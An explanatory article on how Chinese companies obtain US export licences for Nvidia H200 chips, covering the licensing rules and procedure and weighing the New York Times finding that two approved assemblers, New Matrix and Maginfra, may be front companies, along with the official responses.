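# Responses to the finding that US-approved Nvidia chip buyers in China may be front companies

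## How does a Chinese company get US permission to buy an H200?

The H200 is a processor that the American company Nvidia designs for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since January 2026 the US government has let Nvidia sell it in China, but only to buyers the government approves. It approves them through export licences, which allow a controlled item to be sent to a named foreign party, usually with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and decides licence applications.

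On 7 November 2026 The New York Times reported that New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had cleared to assemble H200s into servers, had an empty registered office. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front company, which obtains goods for a hidden party that could not obtain them openly, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a summary of the investigation for readers in Taiwan. No government has determined that New Matrix is a front company. In September the Times had raised similar doubts about another cleared company, Maginfra. Washington approved both companies under rules that predate both articles, so the rules are not a response to the Times's reporting.

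### The chip and the controls on it

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Washington allowed H200 sales to China but kept the newer Blackwell generation off the market there. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* puts the H200's performance at roughly six times that of the H20, which Nvidia could sell in China under earlier limits. The H200 is still powerful enough to train modern large models. Unlike most Chinese AI chips, it also runs CUDA, the Nvidia software that much of the world's AI code is written for.

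The US began banning exports of its best AI chips to China in 2022, and the H100, a close relative of the H200, has been off limits since late that year. The Biden administration feared that China's military would use such chips, as DW explains. Nvidia responded by building weaker chips that fell under the limits. The Trump administration restricted one of these, the H20, in April 2025, then began issuing licences for approved buyers in July, according to Fortune (2025). In August Trump offered to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the government expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported, and the company warned investors that such a demand could draw it into litigation.

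On 8 December 2025, Trump (2025) announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that 25% would go to the United States. He mocked the "degraded" products that Biden-era limits had led companies to build. According to Tom's Hardware, officials had apparently come to think that selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell would slow China's drive to make its own chips without giving up the American lead. The opposing worry, as Fortune (2025) noted, was that advanced chips could help China compete with the US in AI. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reported the day after the announcement that it was unclear how much China would buy, since Beijing had told companies not to use US technology.

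### The January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its merits and may still refuse a licence. In BIS's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

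To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (its peak speed multiplied by the bit-length of the numbers it works on) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and a rival chip from AMD, the MI325X, both fall below these limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the US when BIS published the rule.

The exporter then has to certify that it meets a series of conditions, several of which protect American customers. One limits the total processing power of each product that it can send to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the US, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. Since all H200s have the same processing power, this works out as a cap on units. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau, and the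 cap would rise as its US shipments grew. The exporter must also show with data that the Chinese orders will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American users.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory tests the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the US, do the testing there, and hold no stake in any party to the deal. It may test a sample from each batch. BIS's press release described this as a check of "performance and security", but under the regulation the laboratory confirms technical specifications such as processing performance and memory bandwidth. This stops an exporter from substituting a better chip, but it doesn't verify who receives the shipment.

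The conditions on the buyer's side begin with military use. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. It also confirms that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a special licence, and that no such party will get remote access to the chips. To support this, the exporter must give BIS:

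- a description of how the ultimate consignee, the company that ends up holding the chips, screens its own customers (these are the "Know Your Customer" procedures);
- an account of the physical security at that company;
- a list of every intended customer who would rent the chips' computing power over the internet from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them;
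- where the consignee does rent out computing power, an assurance that it will not pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users whom the licence does not disclose, unless BIS authorises it.

The exporter gets most of this information from the buyer. It must look up the parent companies of remote customers, but none of the January certifications requires it to state who owns the buyer itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) committed to routinely checking the accuracy of "relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks fit, which leaves much to the discretion of the officials handling the file. These were the conditions in January. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force from 19 November, amended the same parts of the regulations.

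### One application from start to finish

The exporter, generally Nvidia for the H200, applies for permission, rather than the Chinese company. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), released with licensing records on 19 November, attributes to Nvidia the requests that relied on what the committee called "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

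A licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application. If Nvidia wants to sell H200s to a Chinese internet company and a second Chinese firm will build them into servers, the application must include both firms. The Commerce Department cleared New Matrix for this server-building role, which is easy to overlook because an assembler may handle thousands of chips without ever running an AI model. Distributors are another kind of middleman. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* lists Lenovo and Foxconn as approved distributors alongside buyers such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com.

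Nvidia files the application through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) online system, with the certifications attached or with a promise to supply them before export. If it includes neither, BIS reviews the application under its default presumption of denial. The application then follows the ordinary procedure for export licences. BIS's *Part 750* lays out this procedure and sets a time limit for nearly every step.

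BIS has nine days from registering the application to approve it, say that it intends to deny it, ask for missing information, or refer it to other departments. It is supposed to weigh the reliability of each party to the transaction and any available intelligence. The departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense and State have the most obvious interest here, because BIS controls these chips on grounds of "regional stability", which the regulation assigns to both. A department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the law. If it sends no recommendation, BIS treats it as having no objection.

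Officials can also order a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is, whether it is reliable, and whether the statements in the application are true. This step most resembles what the Times's reporters did when they went to New Matrix's address. The regulation does not make the check automatic. If the Chinese government or the company prevents a check, BIS takes that into account in its decision.

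When the departments disagree, the dispute climbs a ladder:

1. The Operating Committee takes the case first. Its chair considers the recommendations and anything the applicant says in person, then decides alone, without a vote, within 14 days. (BIS's own description of the body, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)*, gives 14 days as an average.)
2. A department that dislikes the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, in a letter from an official whom the Senate has confirmed or someone acting in such a post. The committee decides by majority vote within 11 days.
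3. The next appeal, again within five days, goes to the Export Administration Review Board under the Secretary of Commerce. This time the head of the department has to ask. The board also votes, and also has 11 days.
4. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the president.

If every stage takes the maximum time, the total is exactly 90 days, the regulation's deadline for resolving an application or sending it to the president. The process can take much longer in practice, because the count excludes time spent on pre-licence checks and on negotiating conditions with the applicant. The H200 licences involved such negotiations. In February 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had to live with the licence terms, while the company was resisting some of them, including the Know Your Customer provisions, according to *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing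 Terms* (Tahir, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it writes to the applicant with its reasons, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. If it approves, Nvidia must tell the other parties what the licence covers and which conditions apply to them. BIS can revoke any licence without notice. If someone made a misleading statement or concealed a material fact in the application, the licence counts as void from the day BIS issued it. That would apply if a cleared company turned out to be a front and the application had hidden the fact.

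Nvidia said in late February that it had its first H200 licence, for a small number of chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Beijing also requires an import licence, and the first H200s did not arrive under that system until August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

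### Why the chips travel through the United States

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so the short route to China would be a direct one. The January rule closes it. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for transfers within China, as the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. The laboratory tests have to take place on American soil as well. (The presumption against transfers inside China matters for a different reason: a licensed buyer cannot simply pass its chips to another Chinese company.)

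Sending the chips through the US also lets the government collect a duty on them. On 14 January, the day after BIS issued its rule, Trump signed a proclamation placing a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, under a 1962 law that allows a president to restrict imports for national security reasons. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and public bodies. The duty therefore falls on chips that are not intended for use in the US, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

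An H200 bound for China first enters the US as an import, and customs collects 25% of its value. The laboratory tests a sample of the batch, and Nvidia then exports the chips under its licence. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that are later exported (a refund known as drawback), but the proclamation rules that out. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the charge on sales to China took the form of an import duty. The duty has a published legal basis, which the 15% charge on the H20 never had. The rate is the same for every buyer, and paying it involves no extra check on the buyer.

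### The Entity List and the Pentagon list

News reports often describe Chinese companies as "blacklisted", but the US keeps several blacklists, and two of them matter for the H200.

The Entity List restricts exports directly. Exporters need a special licence to send controlled goods to a company on the list, and BIS usually refuses. A committee of several departments votes on additions and removals, and a department that loses can appeal through the same levels as in a licence dispute, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. For the H200, a listing is close to a ban, because an exporter cannot make the January certifications if any party to the deal is on the list.

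The Defense Department keeps a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies that operate in the US, known as the Pentagon list or, after the section of law behind it, the 1260H list. The June 2026 edition has 188 names, and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the determinations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were among the additions. The list's main legal effect is to restrict the Pentagon's own purchasing. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the department may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and that a ban on indirect contracting follows a year later. Being listed brings no immediate sanctions and does not bar anyone from exporting to the company.

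Being on the Pentagon list can still make exporters nervous. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that dealing with a listed company carries some risk under the separate export rules on "military end users", which the January rule also excludes. But being listed does not by itself make a company a military end user, and the Commerce Department has licensed H200-class chips for listed companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all both approved buyers and alleged military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), although some approved buyers were added to the list only after their licences were granted. The Defense Department draws up the Pentagon list and may also review every licence application.

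The Entity List is much the stricter of the two, but it applies only to the parties it names. Chinese company records link New Matrix's owners to an investment fund that the US blacklisted in 2024, but that link does not put New Matrix itself on the list. BIS has written an affiliates rule that would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but has suspended it.

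## What did the investigation find, and were the companies fronts?

Reporters from The New York Times visited the registered addresses of two Chinese companies that Washington had cleared to handle H200s and found nobody working at either. Both companies also had apparent ties to businesses on the Entity List. These findings make it reasonable to suspect that both are front companies, but they don't show that either obtained a chip for a hidden party. The day after the November article, 彭 noted that nobody had been charged and that there was no public evidence that chips meant for New Matrix had gone to anyone who should not have them.

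Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish translation of their November article, wrote that New Matrix had passed the Commerce Department's security review although they could find little evidence in China that it really existed. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), an English summary, names two more approved companies that raised concern, for a different reason:

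| Company | Cleared to | Registered office | Reported tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Matrix | Assemble H200s into servers for another customer | Bare, unlit unit in Beijing | Two main owners appear in records of companies connected to Wise Road, a fund on the Entity List |
| Maginfra | Assemble H200s into servers for another customer | Locked room with unused furniture | Patents and personnel in common with Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List |
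| Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology | Buy or handle H200s | No report of an empty office | Ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers |
| Shanghai Jiatang | Buy or handle H200s | No report of an empty office | Ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers |

### New Matrix

New Matrix's registered address is in a recently built industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing. The reporters found "a hollow gray shell" there, with wires hanging from the ceiling in place of lights. The building's directory did not list the company, and staff at the park's property management office had no record of it. On 6 November, the day before the Times published, New Matrix's website showed no employees, vacancies or company history, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), an automated summary of the coverage.

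This is the firmest evidence in the article. Reporters saw the room, and others can check by visiting it. The directory and the property office also make it unlikely that the reporters went to the wrong room. But nearly all of this evidence concerns a single address, and the reporters would have found much the same thing if New Matrix had registered there and never moved in.

New Matrix was 17 months old when the article appeared, so it dates from around June 2025, about six months before Trump announced the H200 policy. Unless its founders anticipated the policy, they did not create the company to get H200 licences, though a company with no business can easily be put to a new use. Its age is a bigger problem for the officials who vetted it, because they had very little history on which to judge its reliability.

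The US government approved New Matrix to build H200s into AI servers for another customer, not as the final buyer. The coverage AiSeek summarised did not include the customer's name or the number of chips. A server assembler installs the processors in a machine with memory, networking and cooling, tests it and delivers it. This work doesn't require a data centre, so the lack of one would not be evidence that New Matrix is a front. It does require a workshop or an outside manufacturer, and the reporters found neither at the address they visited.

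The role also makes diversion possible, because an assembler has the chips before the customer does. A licence that names a respectable customer still fails if the servers never reach that customer.

The suspicion about who is behind New Matrix comes from Chinese company records. Two of its main owners also appear in the records of businesses connected to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm, and to its founder, Li Bin, according to Times of AI. The Commerce Department put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024. According to AiSeek, its stated reason was that the firm had helped the Chinese government acquire companies with strategically sensitive chip technology. Li also chairs Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group. A Unigroup subsidiary, New H3C Semiconductor Technologies, has been on the list since 2021 over work with the Chinese military.

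HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a short Hungarian summary, calls Li the founder of New Matrix. This looks like a mistake, since the fuller summaries describe Li as the founder of Wise Road. If it were correct, the tie would be much more direct.

So the chain runs from New Matrix to two of its owners, from them to other companies, and from those companies to Wise Road. Any of these steps could be loose:

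- A person can appear in a company's records as a shareholder, a director, a supervisor or its legal representative, and may have left years ago.
- A company "connected to" Wise Road might belong to it outright, or might once have sold it a small stake.
- China's public company registry gives names without identity numbers, so a match on a common name needs support from something else, such as a shared address.

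Two owners' links to the same fund are harder to attribute to chance than one owner's would be. But many people in the industry will have past links to a fund that has bought into many chip businesses. The reported tie does not make Wise Road an owner of New Matrix, and ownership records cannot show where a chip went.

Two analysts who examined company records and other Chinese-language material told the Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. This interpretation goes beyond the records. It is informed and probably deserves more weight than a layperson's guess, but it isn't separate evidence.

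A private equity firm has little use for AI servers of its own, so if the analysts are right, the hidden party is more likely a business Wise Road has invested in. The summaries of the article don't name any such business.

### Maginfra

The Times had reported a similar case in September. One of its reporters went to the listed address of Maginfra, which also held a licence to assemble H200 servers for another customer, and found a locked room with empty furniture and no visible sign of a company, according to AiSeek. This is less odd than bare concrete, since the furniture suggests that somebody at least planned to work there.

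Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, which the US put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. HardverFokusz.hu reports that they base the link on shared patents and personnel, and 彭 reports that they think Maginfra may be an offshoot of Inspur.

Shared patents are better evidence of a working relationship than names in an ownership register, because someone had to do the research and agree on who would own it, but their strength as evidence depends on their dates. A patent that the two companies filed together after 2023 would suggest that they still cooperate, while an older one could have moved to Maginfra with the engineers who invented it. Shared personnel is weaker evidence, because any new Chinese server company would want to hire people from Inspur, and a founder who had left Inspur for good would look the same in the records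 as one who still took instructions from it.

Inspur does have an obvious motive. It builds servers but cannot openly get Nvidia's best chips, and Maginfra's licence covers exactly the work Inspur does.

It may also have a precedent. In another investigation that September, the Times reported that Inspur had renamed its California business Aivres after the 2023 listing, and that Aivres kept the same offices and workforce. Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), carrying a report by the Indian news agency IANS, states that at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology went to China between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of Aivres's exports were servers with Blackwell chips, which went to China through Southeast Asia. Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026), another version of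 the IANS report, treats all this as an allegation.

The Aivres story makes the suspicion about Maginfra more believable, but it isn't evidence about Maginfra. Aivres was Inspur's renamed American arm, and its trade in Blackwell servers didn't involve H200 licences. Maginfra is a Chinese company with US permission for the work it proposed to do.

The two investigations also differ in the quality of their evidence. In the Aivres investigation, the Times and the trade-data company ImportGenius analysed records of completed shipments. The case against Maginfra rests on an unused office and an overlap with Inspur.

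The case that Maginfra is a front is arguably stronger than the case against New Matrix. There are fewer signs that New Matrix exists, but the Maginfra case includes a named company on the Entity List that would want the chips and know how to use them.

### Yindun, Jiatang and the muddled summaries

The concern about Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang is that they have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. The Times called New Matrix the second approved H200 handler without a visible presence at its address, after Maginfra, so Yindun and Jiatang are not in that group. No analyst cited in the summaries calls them fronts. Times of AI lists both as approved but does not specify whether Washington cleared them to buy chips or only to handle them.

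A company can be what it appears to be and still have a shareholder that sells to the Chinese military. How worrying this is depends on the size of the stake, whether it brings control, and what the shareholder sells, since military suppliers include makers of both office software and missile parts. Having such a shareholder doesn't by itself make a company a military user under the January rule. If Yindun rents out computing power, as its name suggests, its customers may matter more than its owners.

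Several summaries combined these separate findings. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* links the two companies with empty offices to "sanctioned Chinese military suppliers". That is roughly fair for Maginfra, if the link to Inspur is correct, but misleading for New Matrix, because the Commerce Department listed Wise Road over its acquisitions, and the military connection appears only through Li's other role at Unigroup. The headline also describes two assemblers as buyers and calls the chip banned, although Nvidia may sell it in China under licence.

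HardverFokusz.hu makes a similar mistake about military suppliers, and it claims in its title that Chinese phantom companies got hold of Nvidia's AI chips. The Times reported that the two companies had permission to handle chips, which doesn't establish that they ever received any.

The headline of 彭's Chinese-language article wrongly places the empty premises at a plant in the United States, while the text correctly puts them in Beijing. The article also uses the word 空殼, "empty shell", which in Chinese as in English can mean either an empty building or a company with no real business, whereas the Times's phrase described the building.

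*美准中企經手輝達晶片 紐時揭兩公司辦公室空蕩、背景關係可疑*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, distinguishes the companies with military ties from the two with empty offices, which it calls 新矩陣 (New Matrix) and 至索 (Maginfra). But it refers to "dozens" of approved companies, while the Times reported about two dozen. It also raises the possibility that the shareholders behind the two are on the Entity List or are "white gloves", a Chinese idiom for people who act for someone else. The reported link for New Matrix is looser, because its owners appear in the records of companies connected to a fund on the list.

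### Innocent reasons for an empty office

An empty registered office shows that a company isn't operating at that address, but it might be operating somewhere else or might not have started yet. It might also exist only on paper, which would make it a shell company but not necessarily a front.

There are a few ordinary ways in which New Matrix or Maginfra could have ended up with an office like this:

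- **It registered in one place and works in another.** Chinese local governments have long competed for company registrations with tax rebates and other incentives, and agents supply addresses for the purpose. If an agent held the lease, the property office might never have heard of New Matrix. There should then be a real workplace somewhere, and the company could easily point to it.
- **The unit wasn't ready.** Developers in China often hand over commercial space as bare concrete and leave the tenant to install the lights. In a new park, this explains the dangling wires very well. It explains the property office badly, since the people who manage a building normally know who is about to move in.
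- **There was nothing to assemble.** The first H200s to arrive under Beijing's import licences came only in August 2026, and supplies have stayed limited. A new company has little reason to pay rent and engineers while it waits for chips. This is probably the best of the innocent explanations, and it covers Maginfra's unused furniture too.
- **A larger group set it up to hold the licence.** Businesses often put a risky or politically awkward line of work into a separate company with hardly any staff. This is harmless if the group behind it is one that Washington would have approved anyway. If the group is Inspur, it is close to the definition of a front.

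None of these explains the links to Wise Road and Inspur, which make the empty offices suspicious. A start-up with no visible premises is unremarkable, but it is much stranger for one to have a US licence to handle some of the most sought-after chips in the world and two owners who can be traced to a listed fund.

Two empty offices among about two dozen approved companies are a poor guide to how many of the others might be fronts. Reporters tend to look hardest at names nobody recognises, and the full list of approved companies was not public when the article appeared.

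Even if New Matrix was simply waiting for chips, officials approved a company with no visible staff or record of doing the work. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times of "a ton of concerns" about whether the Commerce Department and Nvidia were doing enough to make sure companies follow their licence terms, Tom's Hardware reports. According to HardverFokusz.hu, she also worried that chips meant for server assembly could end up in prohibited networks. Both concerns are about oversight and would hold even if New Matrix turned out to be harmless. BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks.

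### What would prove a front

To show that New Matrix or Maginfra is a front, an investigator would have to identify the party behind it and establish that this party could not get the chips openly and that the company was obtaining them for that party.

Most of the evidence so far is about control, but ownership registers are weak proof of it. Bank records would be much better, because they would show who paid for the company and who was going to pay for the chips. A nominee agreement, in which the registered shareholder promises to hold shares for someone else, would nearly settle the question, as would messages in which managers took instructions from Wise Road or Inspur.

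The second part is easy to show for Inspur and Wise Road, which are both on the Entity List. It is harder to show if the party behind New Matrix is another business that Wise Road has invested in. While the affiliates rule is suspended, such a business can apply under its own name, even if Wise Road owns most of it. It might still prefer to hide for fear of a refusal. That would be a good reason to review the licence, but it would not make New Matrix a front for a party that the rules shut out.

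For the last part, an inspector could start by visiting the customer for whom the company was supposed to build servers, counting the machines and comparing the chips' serial numbers with Nvidia's shipping records. If the servers were missing, or were running in an Inspur data centre, little doubt would remain. A contract to pass the servers on would show the plan just as well, even before any chips were diverted.

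It should be much easier for an honest company to clear its name. New Matrix could show an inspector its workshop and name its customer. Neither company answered the Times's questions, but their silence is weak evidence either way, because a Chinese business that handles American chips while Beijing promotes domestic ones has other reasons to avoid publicity.

BIS's licence files may show whether the application disclosed New Matrix's tie to Wise Road. If it did and officials approved New Matrix anyway, the company did not hide the tie from Washington, and the argument is about the officials' judgement. If the applicant knew of the tie and concealed it, the licence could be void. The files may also contain nothing on the point, because the January certifications do not cover the buyer's ownership.

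## How did the Trump administration respond?

The only known official reply to the Times's report on New Matrix came from a BIS spokesman, who defended how the bureau reviews applications. As of 3 December 2026, there was no public sign that BIS had revoked, suspended or re-examined the licences involving New Matrix or Maginfra.

President Trump and his officials often talked about Nvidia in those weeks, but mostly because of the Megaspeed scandal, which broke within days of the New Matrix article. The scandal involves alleged chip diversion through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and a former Megaspeed executive's relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. It largely concerns Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China at all.

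### The reply from BIS

The spokesman told the Times that BIS carefully reviews every application. He also said that BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, according to Times of AI.

None of this explains how New Matrix passed review. The regulations already require BIS to review every application, so the statement doesn't show how closely officials examined this one. New Matrix was between seven and 17 months old when BIS cleared it. A full explanation would cover what record of work the company could show at that age, whether anyone ordered a pre-licence check, and whether officials knew that two of its owners appear in records connected to Wise Road.

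The penalties BIS collected in 2025 are not relevant here, because case-by-case review of H200 applications began in January 2026 and none of the penalties can have come from a breach of a licence granted under it. Large fines may still give an exporter like Nvidia a reason to check its partners, but they are much less of a deterrent to a company with no staff and an empty office.

The new officers are more relevant, because they could visit an assembler or trace a missing server. But enforcement staff mostly deal with what happens after BIS grants a licence, and some of the 90 may have joined after New Matrix got its clearance. The reported reply did not include the number who work on China or the H200.

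BIS's silence is partly excusable because US export control law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so a spokesman could not simply have shown a reporter New Matrix's application. The commerce secretary can release such information if he decides that doing so serves the national interest, but there is no report that Howard Lutnick did so for New Matrix. The spokesman could still have described the checks that BIS generally runs on server assemblers without naming any company.

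The administration's reply better addresses Liza Tobin's complaint, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia was doing the "due diligence needed" on licence terms. She was talking about supervision after approval, and hiring enforcement officers is at least the right kind of response.

Tom's Hardware went further than Tobin and asked whether the department was rubber-stamping applications. The empty office is better evidence of a failure to review applications properly than of broken licence terms, since there is no public evidence that New Matrix ever had any chips to misuse. In its reply, BIS addressed this charge only by saying that it reviews everything carefully, and the spokesman offered no evidence for that.

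### Did Kessler rush the approvals?

Twelve days after the New Matrix article, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* gave more reason to doubt the assurance. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, it reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had in recent months pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster. Two of them said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

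Stanciuc's account includes no reply from Kessler or the Commerce Department, and The Next Web, which published it, had not independently verified the claims. The account also does not link the pressure to New Matrix or Maginfra. The allegation concerns the same kind of licence and, if true, would help explain a careless approval, but it is not evidence that either company benefited.

It is also unclear whether Kessler did anything irregular. BIS could properly approve a sale "over objections" if the Defense Department had objected and then lost its appeals or decided not to appeal. It would be much more serious if Kessler had told staff to issue licences before the objectors had a chance to appeal. Stanciuc's account doesn't establish which happened.

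The regulations set deadlines, and a manager may reasonably want staff to meet them. But a pre-licence check can add weeks to an application, so it is tempting to skip when the head of the bureau wants quick approvals. This is probably the most important check for a new company with no track record.

The timing of the approvals roughly fits the allegation that Kessler hurried staff. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies by mid-May and about two dozen by early November. If the two counts cover the same kinds of company, more than half of the approvals came during the period of the alleged hurrying or shortly before it. The date of New Matrix's clearance is not public, so it is unclear whether it was one of them.

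Kessler's closest thing to a defence is testimony he gave before the New Matrix article and The Information's story appeared. On 14 July he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes the same testimony as saying that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong.

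This limits how much harm a bad approval could have done by July. It doesn't show whether BIS was vetting companies properly, because a licence for tens of thousands of chips is equally risky to grant whether or not the first shipment has left. It also makes the alleged hurry a bit puzzling. Stanciuc notes that by November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while China held back its own approvals. Faster US licensing would therefore not have got many more chips to customers.

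Another report offers only limited support for The Information's story. On 14 November, *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) described the department as under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. This may refer to Megaspeed instead. The headline is about delayed controls, which was the complaint over Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's public complaint the day before was also about Megaspeed.

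### What Trump, Bessent and Hassett said

Trump discussed the H200 after the Times's report, but he talked about the chip itself, not about the questionable company that had permission to handle it. In a Fox News interview in Shenzhen on 18 November, he called the chip "semi-obsolete" and predicted that Blackwell would make it fully obsolete within a year, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Blackwell for China* (2026). He also said that the US could allow Blackwell sales to China "in two years or three years", since Nvidia was already working on a successor.

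On 29 November, Trump told reporters that China should not have Blackwell chips. Voltgrid interprets this as a refusal for now, which is compatible with the earlier remark. Neither statement came with a new export rule.

Calling the H200 semi-obsolete defends the policy of selling it, since it matters less who ends up with a chip that will soon be unimportant. But the January rule bars military users and companies on the Entity List regardless of the chip's age, and a hidden buyer such as Inspur could still find an ageing chip useful.

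Bessent's criticism of the Commerce Department was sharper, but it was about Megaspeed. On 13 November the treasury secretary told CNBC he was frustrated that the department had taken so long to restrict exports to the company. For months, Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had all favoured putting Megaspeed on an export control list, according to an Associated Press story carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). "Commerce has the pen", Bessent said, as quoted in *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*, a timeline by the news aggregator Semblen.

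This makes The Information's story somewhat easier to believe, because other departments had already disagreed with Commerce over a decision affecting Nvidia's sales. It doesn't establish that they objected to any H200 licence. On 16 November, Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed" the Megaspeed listing to avoid a blow-up with China.

Treasury Secretary Bessent also gave Nvidia ten days to answer questions about its chips in China. On the seventh day, 22 November, he said that the government still lacked the answers, according to Voltgrid News' *Hassett on NVIDIA Chips for China* (2026). The deadline should have fallen around 25 November, but it is unclear whether Nvidia met it. Voltgrid was still citing Bessent's remark on 29 November. The request seems to have come from the Megaspeed affair, since Voltgrid treats it as part of the story about diverted Blackwell chips. Questions about "China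 chips" could also cover the licensed H200s, but there is no report that Bessent asked about New Matrix or Maginfra.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, came closest to promising a change in policy. On CNN on 29 November, he said that export policy "has to be tightened up" if Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China, whether directly or through data centres. He was responding to a Bloomberg report about a data centre in Shanghai with links to the former Megaspeed executive, where two Chinese firms had reportedly set up Blackwell chips. Hassett did not acknowledge that the diversion had happened or specify what the government would tighten.

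The H200 is not one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, so the promise would not cover it even if Bloomberg's report proved correct. In the same interview, Hassett said the policy was meant to let American companies sell older chips abroad while keeping the latest models restricted. New Matrix got its clearance under that policy.

### Lutnick's testimony

Lutnick runs the department that granted the licences and could say more about New Matrix than any of the others. But his reported statements after the article were mostly about whether he would testify to the Senate Banking Committee.

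Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first agreed to appear on 10 December, then backed out. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called this "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), citing Politico. A White House official announced on 1 December that Lutnick would accept a new date. EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia's China-Related Chips* (2026) cites three people familiar with the talks who said the White House had originally told him not to attend. The White House denies this, according to Semblen.

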